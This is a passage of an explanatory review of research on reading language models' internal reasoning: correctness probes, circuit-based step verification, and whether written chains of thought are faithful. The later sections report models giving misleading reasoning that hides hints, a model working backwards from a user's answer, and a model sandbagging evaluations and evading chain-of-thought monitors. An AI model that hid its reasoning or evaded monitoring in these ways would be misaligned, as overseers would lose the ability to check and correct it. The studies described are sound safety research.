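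To test how much the vectors could do alone, the researchers obscured the numbers in the problem by averaging activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. Vectors from unrelated problems worked equally well if they contained the right intermediate results, which suggests that the model mainly used those results from the vectors.

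These are good variable explanations, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers knew which intermediate numbers to look for, and most of the other tokens in the readings had very low probability and were hard to interpret. The model had learned to reason in words at the same time, which may have kept its vectors close to ordinary vocabulary. Nanda's review warns that longer training in latent reasoning could move a model's representations away from human language and make them harder to read with any method that translates activations into words.

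## Detecting wrong steps from internal signals

A lens shows what a model represents, but someone still has to judge whether the reasoning is sound. A correctness probe is meant to automate that judgement by predicting from activations alone whether an answer or a step is right. An accurate probe could reveal errors that readers of the text would miss, although it doesn't explain the computation.

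### Training a correctness probe

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes for six open reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. The models had between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training sets. Such models often reach an answer, doubt it and try another route, so one chain of thought can contain several intermediate answers. The researchers prepared the training data in four steps:

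1. They ran each model on problems with known answers.
2. They split the text where the model changed course, using words such as "wait" and "alternatively" as signs, and merged pieces until each contained an intermediate answer.
3. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted these answers and labelled them right or wrong.
4. They recorded the last layer's activation at the end of each piece.

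The probe learns to turn an activation h into a probability. In its simplest form, this is:

P(right) = σ(w · h + b)

Training determines w and b, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers also tried probes with an extra layer, but many of the best probes had this simple form.

AUROC, a common measure of a probe's accuracy, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Most of the probes scored above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and the one for a 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, a difficult American school math competition.

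The probabilities were also fairly well calibrated. If a probe gives a group of answers an 80% chance of being right and 75% of them are right, the calibration error for that group is 0.05. The average error ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across models and datasets.

Probes for an 8-billion-parameter model transferred unevenly to other datasets. Each row below gives the AUROC of one probe:

| Training problems | GSM8K | MATH (competition problems) | AIME | KnowLogic (logic puzzles) |
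|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Calibration worsened more than ranking. On AIME, the calibration error was 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME but between 0.25 and 0.31 for probes trained on other datasets. Research mathematics probably differs more from any of these datasets than they differ from one another, so a probe's estimate of 80% there could be very unreliable.

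Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece of reasoning and 14 percentage points lower a tenth of the way through. When they stopped a model as soon as the probe rated an answer as very likely to be right, the model wrote up to 24% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy.

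### Validity, difficulty and confidence

A probe learns whatever separates right from wrong answers in its training data, which may not be whether the reasoning is valid. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right and 30% of hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would still predict correct answers with an AUROC of 0.81.

Labels based on final answers don't reliably show whether a step is valid. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method, and a probe trained on these labels learns to treat that step as right.

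Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem helps show whether a probe detects errors or only difficult problems. Yuan, Su and colleagues made this comparison in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), after training probes on nine models. Their probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95 on new problems, compared with 0.67 for asking the model how confident it was. On the 18 problems that the model solved both rightly and wrongly, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones. This suggests that the probe detects more than difficulty, but the sample is small. The gap was much smaller for a 14-billion-parameter model (0.50 against 0.45), and there was no significant difference for the one reasoning model.

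Much of the probe's 0.95 score probably came from recognising hard problems, which can't help it choose between solutions to the same problem. The researchers generated 12 solutions to each problem and used the probe to choose one. With Qwen2.5-3B, its choices were right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for random choices and 75% for the most common answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than chance.

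The probe may also detect patterns that are visible in the text. Yuan and colleagues argue that models conceal their awareness of errors, because activations from the first step predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the text of that step scored 0.59. But their text classifier was crude, since it used only which words appeared. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one for whole solutions, with eleven features such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. On two Qwen3 models, it scored 0.78 and 0.77, while the probe scored 0.81 on both. The researchers had decided beforehand that the probe would have to lead by at least 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and it fell short.

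Memorisation is harder to rule out. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) point out that the MATH problems were public before developers trained the models that Zhang and colleagues studied, so those probes may have partly detected memorised answers. To avoid this, Nwadike and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on a number puzzle. The model has to combine some of six numbers to reach a target, and a program can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable after each move. For example, with the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 keeps the target reachable because 500 − 75 = 425.

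By the end of a solution, probes predicted with an AUROC of about 0.94 whether this model's final answer was right. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this result, so a network can develop a real signal of whether it is on track, at least on a puzzle with simple rules.

Such a signal may still reflect little more than the model's confidence. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) tested six models that write code by repeatedly refining a draft, and found that probes did not consistently outperform the models' own confidence. The next study found that probes had a clear advantage on mathematics.

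### Finding the step that went wrong

A probe trained on final answers can at best indicate that there is an error somewhere in the solution. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) trained a probe on labels for individual steps and compared it with process reward models, which are language models that read a written solution and grade each step. The probe had fewer than 10 million parameters, while the largest reward models had 8 billion.

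The researchers used a measure that suits rare errors. It combines the share of errors a method finds with the share of its alarms that are real. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about as much as the proportion of steps that are wrong. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the best uncertainty measure and the best grader on each dataset:

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet (university-level proofs) |
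|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| The model's own uncertainty | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Probe on activations | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Text-based grader | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The probe clearly detects more than ordinary uncertainty, and it nearly matches much larger graders. But it did worst on proofs, where it was only moderately better than guessing. Results also varied between models. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the probe scored 0.68 on proofs, slightly above the best grader, but only 0.54 on GSM8K, where the grader scored 0.93.

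A language model also supplied the labels for these tests. Its labels matched human labels about 90% of the time on a sample that included proof steps, so some of the probe's apparent mistakes may have been labeling errors.

*HSRM* (2026) similarly reads activations at the end of each written step, but uses them to choose among several complete solutions. This is easier than finding an error, because the scores only have to rank a good solution first.

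Subhnil and colleagues defined the failing step by what the model could still achieve. They paused a solution at many points and had the model continue it several times from each. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates V_t, the chance of success after step t. The best value still to come is:

V*_t = the largest of V_t, V_t+1, …, V_T

Here T is the last step. The failing step is the first at which V* drops to 0.1 or below. Suppose the chances at the start and after each of four steps are 0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0. Then V* is 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so step 3 is the failing step. V* doesn't fall to 0.3 after step 1 because the chance rises back to 0.5 after step 2.

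The researchers trained a probe to find this step and compared it with a rule that always guessed a point late in the solution, regardless of its content. On 2,289 failed solutions from the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. An average of several probes did beat the rule under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain some information about where the solution failed. Each label came from only a few continuations, so the labels could also be too noisy for a better score.

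More worryingly, their ordinary correctness probe on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could have rescued at any point. A different probe on the same activations showed the opposite pattern, so the way researchers train a probe affects which errors it misses.

### Knowing about an error without fixing it

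If a model used its internal signal of correctness to guide its reasoning, strengthening the signal might improve its answers. Yuan and colleagues removed the direction associated with errors from the activations, but accuracy rose by at most four percentage points and sometimes fell. When they blended activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The blending test is weak evidence for this, because inserting activations from a different text can garble the output regardless of what they represent.

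The number puzzle gives better evidence. Nwadike and colleagues tried directions from probes, differences between average activations, and directions optimised to make right answers more likely. They applied these to different parts of the network, at different strengths and at different points in the solution, but none consistently helped. In one set of tests on 256 problems, the best attempt corrected five answers and spoiled three.

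An internal signal can help detect wrong steps even if it doesn't influence the model's reasoning. But if it is only a by-product of that reasoning, there is less reason to expect it to keep tracking errors on unfamiliar problems.

### Checking the circuit behind each step

Circuit-based reasoning verification looks for errors in how the components of a network interact. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, developed the method at Meta and tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It works as follows:

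1. Replace each feed-forward block with a transcoder, as in earlier circuit tracing.
2. Build and prune an attribution graph for each written step.
3. Turn the graph into a fixed list of measurements, such as how many features are active, how strong they are, which layers they are in and how densely they connect.
4. Train a classifier on the measurements from steps labelled right or wrong.

The researchers used true-or-false expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. A program checked the steps for the first two tasks. A larger language model labelled the GSM8K steps, and people reviewed a substantial share of them. The middle three columns below give AUROC:

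| Task | Best method using output probabilities | Best method using activations | Circuit method | Sound steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 37% |
| GSM8K | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 80% |

The circuit method was best on every task, but it was compared with a limited set of methods. Those using output probabilities measure the model's uncertainty, and none evaluates the argument as a process reward model does. The simple activation probes scored only 0.53 to 0.56, far below the probes in other studies, so a better-trained probe might have narrowed the gap.

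The method also transferred poorly. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on GSM8K, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 0.44, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance, with scores of 0.65, 0.91 and 0.71. The classifier therefore seems to learn signs of mistakes specific to each task rather than general signs of invalid reasoning. To use it on a new kind of proof, someone would first need many labelled mistakes from similar proofs.

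Its main advantage over a probe is that researchers can trace a flagged step to a specific part of the computation. In one example, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly worked out that 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of adding 7 first, and answered 105. The classifier flagged the multiplication, and the graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplying. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147, the correct answer.

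This is good evidence that the feature contributed to the mistake. It is weaker evidence that the classifier detects what makes a step wrong, because suppressing a multiplication feature would probably make the model less likely to multiply even where multiplying was correct. Zhao and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and say the method takes too much computation to be a practical verifier. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the computation by tracing only selected tokens, and uses the graphs to look for written reasoning that does not match the model's internal computation.

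### How models check sums

Models sometimes check their own work, and two studies have traced how. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, gave four small models short solutions to word problems and asked whether they were valid. Each solution contained a sum of two single-digit numbers and a final answer. The models often noticed the error when a solution contained 5 + 8 = 16 but had 13 as its final answer. When 16 appeared in both places, they usually missed it, and Qwen2.5-1.5B got only 12% of these cases right.

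The models mostly checked whether the two numbers matched. Attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call consistency heads, compared the numbers' digits. Replacing the activations of six such heads changed the model's verdict in many cases.

All the models could do the sums perfectly, but a probe could read the correct result only from layers after this check. The researchers call this separation the validation gap. To test whether it caused the failures, they took an activation from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the correct sum was available, and added it to layer 1. Accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points. This is strong evidence that the gap caused the failures, but only for single-digit sums in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

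In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a number puzzle similar to the one in *ChainSearch*. After each attempt, the model writes either that the attempt works or that the result is not the target. Since the target is in the prompt, the model can check an attempt by comparing its result with the target.

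The researchers found 33 attention heads, out of 576, that attended to the target when the model reached it. Switching off three of them almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, so it kept searching. These heads normally activate neurons in later layers that promote words such as "success". Switching off those neurons made the model less certain but had a smaller effect on whether it judged the solution correct.

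The circuit was much less compact in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. The researchers had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 heads, and the model usually rejected a correct answer at first but then corrected itself. Lee and colleagues do not claim to have found the whole circuit, even in the smaller model, and they note that most tasks don't supply the answer in advance. A proof usually has no target number to check each line against, so a model would need another way to judge it.

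These findings also affect how much weight to give a model's own verdict, because an internal "success" signal could be causally important and still indicate only that two numbers match.

### False alarms in a long proof

Even a fairly accurate detector performs badly when it has to clear every step of a long argument. A detector that clears 90% of sound steps will wrongly flag about 20 steps in a correct 200-step proof. If the false alarms are independent, its chance of clearing the whole proof is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. To average one false alarm per proof of this length, it would have to clear 99.5% of sound steps.

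Now suppose one step is wrong and the detector has a 95% chance of catching it. A reader would have about 21 flagged steps to examine, with a 5% chance that the error was not among them.

The circuit method's false-alarm rates are much higher than 10% at the setting that catches 95% of errors. Out of 200 correct steps, it would wrongly flag about 74 if the steps resembled its arithmetic problems and 159 if they resembled GSM8K. A setting that flags fewer steps would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

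### Where an internal signal still helps

A proof checker doesn't have this problem, and if a formal proof passes, a probe adds no further evidence that it is correct. Internal signals are more useful for arguments that haven't been formalized, where they can suggest which passages to examine first.

A text-based grader, a second language model that reads the written solution, can also detect wrong steps. It can bring in knowledge that the original model lacks, and it works on text from any source. A probe needs access to the model's activations, and researchers have to train a new one for each model. But it uses activations the model has already computed, so it takes far less computation than running a second language model.

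The probe and the grader also detect partly different errors. When Ni and colleagues combined a probe with a strong grader, the score on MATH rose from 0.59 for the grader alone to 0.61, and on proofs from 0.30 to 0.32. These small gains suggest that the activations contain some information the grader did not get from the text.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) give more direct evidence in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write out a solution to each GSM8K problem, then copied single activations from that run into another in which they told the model to answer immediately. At least one of these activations led to the right answer for all but six of the problems the model had got wrong in writing. The test was generous because it counted a success from any token at any of about half the layers. Random activations of the same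 size also worked in 21% of the cases where the real ones had. Still, the result suggests that a model can hold useful information about a solution that its written steps do not use.

For now, such signals are probably best used to choose among several attempts, where a false alarm may mean passing over a good solution but does not mean declaring a correct proof wrong. When Qwen3-8B made ten attempts at each ProofNet problem, Ni and colleagues' best probe chose an acceptable one 78.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for a single attempt. At least one of the ten was acceptable for 97.8% of the problems, so the probe often passed over a good proof.

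## Whether the written reasoning is the reasoning the model used

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its activations, and people outside the company that built the model often have no other evidence of how it reached an answer. But the written steps may not be faithful to the reasoning the model used. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave its unfaithful account of adding 36 and 59 after it had answered, but researchers have also tested the steps that models write before answering.

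"The model's reasoning" can refer to several different texts:

- A raw chain of thought consists of the tokens the model generates before its answer, and it can affect that answer.
- A published summary is a shortened version of the raw chain, usually written by another model. It has no effect on the answer, and it can leave out steps or make them look tidier. OpenAI has shown users summaries instead of raw chains since its first reasoning model in 2024.
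- A polished proof is the text the model writes for its readers. It usually leaves out failed attempts, and it may present the steps in a different order from the one in which the model found them.

The experiments below mostly concern raw chains, or short worked solutions that serve the same purpose. A summary of a faithful raw chain may still be unfaithful.

### Planting a hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, asked two reasoning models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hints included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer and an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek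 R1 in 39%.

Claude's unfaithful chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens, compared with 1,439 for its faithful ones, so the models did not leave out the hints for brevity.

The questions covered general knowledge and graduate-level science, so these percentages may not apply to mathematics. The researchers also tested whether rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems would make its chains of thought more faithful. It did at first, but the improvement levelled off, with the model mentioning the hints in 28% of cases on the general questions and 20% on the science questions.

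In Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Lindsey and colleagues traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when the hint concerned a calculation. They asked it for floor(5 × cos(23423)), where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number, and added that the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute the cosine of such a large number without a calculator, but it wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied this by 5 and answered 4.

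The attribution graph showed that Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer, although its written reasoning looks like an ordinary calculation from the cosine to the result. Haiku took the 4 from the user's message and, because the next step would be to multiply by 5, chose 0.8 as the cosine so that the result would be 4. With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755. Five times that is 3.78, which rounds down to the right answer, 3.

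The researchers compared this with two similar problems. When they asked for floor(5 × √0.64), which Haiku can do, the graph showed that it calculated the square root from 0.64. When they asked the cosine question without a suggested answer, Haiku still wrote down a value, but the graph showed no sign that it had calculated one. Someone reading the three solutions would have had little reason to suspect that Haiku had found the intermediate value in three different ways.

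The cosine case covers only one prompt, but it gives direct evidence about the process, whereas Chen and colleagues inferred the hint's influence from changes in the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) describes another weakness of the hint test in its review of earlier work. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning everything that influenced it. They found that many chains that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness, and that an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the written steps. For example, a hint might lead a model to try a method that then actually produces the answer.

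This objection is only a partial defense of Haiku's written reasoning. The model may well have used the written 0.8 to get 4, but it presented 0.8 as the value of the cosine after working it out from the user's answer.

### Changing the steps and watching the answer

Another approach is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different points and made the model answer immediately. If the answer stays the same no matter how much of the reasoning is cut, the model probably did not need the written reasoning to reach it.

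The written reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. In tests with sums of up to 16 numbers, larger models more often gave the same answer with and without written working, but the working mattered more as the sums got longer.

When researchers insert a mistake into the written reasoning and the answer stays the same, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not have used that step, or it may have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down. A changed answer can be misleading too, because inserting a sentence the model would never have written might disrupt its computation.

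Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided inserting unnatural text by having the model write the alternatives. They measured the influence of each sentence in a solution as follows:

1. Delete the sentence and everything after it.
2. Have the model continue from that point 100 times, each time until it reaches an answer.
3. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence whose meaning differs from the deleted one.
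4. Compare their answers with those from continuations that keep the original sentence.

If 80% of the continuations that keep the sentence reach the right answer, compared with 40% of those that start differently, the sentence has a large influence. It has no influence if both groups reach the same answers, right and wrong, in the same proportions.

The researchers applied this method to competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 solved only some of the time. On average, sentences that stated a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step had more influence than sentences that carried out a calculation.

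One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20. But 6 is 0110 in binary, and the leading zero doesn't count, so the right answer is 19. The model's reasoning was leading to 20 until its thirteenth sentence, which proposed converting the number to decimal as another way to find the answer. After that, the model usually reached 19. If the reasoning had been cut off just after this sentence, the model would still have answered 20 because it had not yet done the conversion. That test would therefore have missed the sentence's importance.

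A step can get a low score even if the model used it. If someone deletes "5 × 4 = 20", the model will probably write the same calculation again, because the preceding sentences already determine what to calculate. The method finds the points where the solution could have gone another way, which are often the most interesting ones in a proof. It does not show why the model produced the decimal conversion, because the computation that led to it happened inside the network before the sentence appeared.

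The method also takes a lot of computation. The chains averaged about 144 sentences, so analysing one solution takes about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long.

### Copying activations from a written solution

Small models clearly benefit from writing out the steps. Mehrafarin and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 84.6% of GSM8K problems with written steps and 8.7% without them. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 89.2% and 19.8%.

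When the researchers copied single activations from written solutions into runs where the model had to answer immediately, some kinds of activation worked much better than others. In Llama, activations from verbs such as "eats" succeeded in 42% of attempts, compared with 13% for those from numbers about to enter a calculation. Activations from the first quarter of the solution also worked better than those from the last quarter (34% compared with 22%). If each activation simply carried the results so far, the later ones should have been more useful.

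This is probably because activations from words often caused the model to start writing out a solution despite the instruction to answer immediately, whereas activations from numbers tended to produce a short, usually wrong answer. Some of the successes may therefore have occurred because the activation triggered written reasoning, not because it already contained the solution.

Dura and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on simple word problems. They copied the outputs of attention heads from a run with written steps into a run without them, just after the words "The answer is". They then measured how far this moved the model towards its behaviour with written steps. If M is the score of the correct token minus the score of its strongest rival, the measure is:

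share recovered = (M_patched − M_without) / (M_with − M_without)

For example, if M is −1 without written steps and 3 with them, and the copied outputs raise it to 1, the share recovered is 2/4, or half.

Copying the output of a single head had little effect, but copying the outputs of many heads together consistently moved the model towards its behaviour with written steps. Random activations did not have this effect. Outputs from a different word problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, so at least part of what the heads carry is not specific to the problem. That part may be closer to a general instruction to work towards a number than to a partial result.

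Both studies show that the written steps change the computation that leads to the answer, but neither shows that a particular line, such as "16 − 3 = 13", describes a subtraction the network carried out at that point.

### Shortcuts in Putnam solutions

Written reasoning can also be misleading when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unjustified shortcuts in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. The researchers left out problems whose answers were easy to guess and checked only solutions with correct answers. Another language model assessed whether each step was essential to the solution and justified, and the researchers then reviewed the suspicious steps by hand.

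The researchers found solutions in which leading models presented an essential step as following from the earlier steps when it did not. For example, a model might check a few small cases and then state the general result as established. They call this an "unfaithful illogical shortcut" because it makes a speculative answer look like a rigorous proof.

There is strong evidence that the arguments were invalid, but weaker evidence about how the models reached their answers. The researchers had only the text, so they could not tell whether a model had guessed the answer, recalled it from its training data or found it by reasoning it did not write down. If a model generalised from a few cases, its written reasoning would describe the process fairly well and misrepresent only how secure the conclusion was.

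A proof checker would reject such a step in a formal proof. The problem is more serious for informal solutions, especially when graders look only at the final answer, because a right answer then gets the same reward whether the solution proves it or only appears to.

### Chains that models compute as they write

The best evidence that written reasoning is faithful comes from simpler problems. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested when models work out the answers to short chains of equations. In one problem, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and the model has to find A. If it works out A while reading the problem, the steps it then writes may play no part in reaching the answer.

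The researchers trained a separate probe for every layer, text position and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No calculation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not succeed by memorising that 2 + 3 makes 5. They then looked for the first position at which any layer's probe exceeded 90% accuracy:

t*(v) = the earliest t for which the largest accuracy(t, layer, v) over all layers is above 0.9

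Positions before the written steps count as negative. If t* is negative, the model knew the value before it began to write.

These are the best probe accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B. Every value is a single digit, so random guessing gives about 10%.

| Problem | Value | Calculations needed | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
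| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, C = 4 + 5 | C (not needed for A) | 1 | 43.7% | 23.7% |

The values became readable one after another, in the order the model wrote them. The probes' accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text, so they were not just detecting a number the model had already written. In the last problem, the probes never reliably found the value of C, which suggests that the model skipped an unnecessary computation.

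All nine models in the study, which had between 3 and 34 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on the first problem. When Llama3.2-3B made a mistake, the probes often found the correct value before the model wrote a wrong one.

The researchers then tested the pattern causally by copying activations from one problem into a run on another, one equation and four layers at a time. Copying them into the written steps could change the final answer to the first problem's answer, but copying them into the original question could not. Each written step depended on the one before it, and the final answer depended mostly on the last few steps.

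This is good evidence that the models used their written steps, but the conditions favoured that result. The prompt contained worked examples that showed the models exactly which steps to write, and the models solved nearly all the problems. They had no hint or memorised answer that would have made the problems easier. A linear probe can also miss a value stored in another form, although the interventions make it less likely that the models relied on a hidden answer. Kudo and colleagues did not study whether a model's internal state before it starts writing determines which steps it writes, which would matter a great deal for a proof.

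### Why hard problems may force a model to write

In this experiment, the models had no easier way to reach the answers, whereas Haiku could start from the user's 4. That difference fits a more general argument about when a chain of thought can be trusted, which is based on the fact that a model's fixed number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can perform in one forward pass.

In an ordinary transformer, attention doesn't carry information from a later layer back to an earlier one, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a token in the text.

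Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step of a calculation needs two. The model can do at most 30 steps in a row before it writes a token, and up to 3,000 if it writes 100 tokens. A token chosen from 128,000 possibilities carries at most 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ is about 131,000, whereas an activation consists of thousands of numbers. A long sequential calculation therefore has to pass through the text repeatedly, in small pieces.

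*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes written reasoning as an opportunity for AI safety, partly because if a model has to write in order to do something difficult, people can check its chain of thought for signs that it intends to misbehave. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring misses some misbehaviour, and warns that developers could weaken it through how they build and train models.

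METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested the argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) by repeating the hint experiment with hints that took some calculation to use. When the hints were too complicated for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, its chain of thought almost always showed that it had used them. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues got such low percentages, because a model can adopt a professor's answer without any working, just as Haiku could divide 4 by 5 within a single pass.

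Even for difficult mathematics, the argument applies only to calculations that need many steps in sequence. A model can do a lot of work in parallel, as Haiku did with the rough size and the last digit of a sum. Extra tokens can help with parallel work even when they are meaningless. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small transformers to decide whether a list contains three items that add up to zero. With a row of dots in place of written steps, the models solved problems that they could not solve by answering immediately, though they needed special training to use the dots.

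Even when a model has to write a result down, it could use abbreviations or a private code, or write one number to stand for another. The text may also leave out some of the reasoning. A model that writes "consider the polynomial x³ − 2" may have compared many alternatives in the forward passes that produced those tokens, and none of them would appear in the text.

### What models solve without writing

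The strength of the argument depends on how much a model can do in a single pass. The small models that Kudo and colleagues studied seem to have been unable to work out even 1 + (2 + 3) in advance, while Claude Opus 4.5 could answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps.

Ryan Greenblatt measured this ability on a wider range of problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025). He gave models fairly easy competition problems and required them to answer immediately. He then estimated how long a typical contestant would need for problems that a model gets right half the time. This time was about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 and had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times are uncertain because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them.

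If the trend continued through 2026, the best models would now solve problems that take a contestant about nine minutes. A research proof can take an expert months, so models should still have to write down much of it. But in nine minutes a contestant can find a useful substitution or prove a small lemma. A model might do the same between two lines of a proof, and the reader would see only the result.

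Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning in its chain of thought.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models solve problems without a chain of thought, and how well they can control what they write in one. Models became better at solving problems without a chain of thought as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers lower perplexity whenever they improve pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so models may gain the ability to reason without writing even if nobody intends it.

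Some changes in architecture also improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could give a model more control over its chain of thought. The researchers regard both measurements as imperfect substitutes for monitorability, or how well an observer can identify important aspects of a model's behaviour. They still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

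Looped transformers weaken the argument from the number of layers. They send their activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. Four passes through 60 layers allow as many sequential steps as 240 ordinary layers, and none of the intermediate results have to appear in the text. OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

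OpenAI's own tests show that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report as describing a "substantial decrease" and lower monitorability across most output lengths. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

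OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in a code within ordinary text. The company infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. This fits the argument about sequential steps, because a model that can neither do a long calculation internally nor disguise it in the text has to write it out legibly.

These tests mostly concern misbehaviour, so their results don't directly measure faithfulness in mathematics. A monitor might correctly conclude from a chain of thought that a model is cheating, even if the chain describes the calculation badly. It might also find nothing suspicious in a proof whose main idea came from computation the model never wrote down. Astra's lower monitorability is therefore indirect evidence about mathematics. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which is more direct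 evidence because a reader can't check steps that aren't written down.

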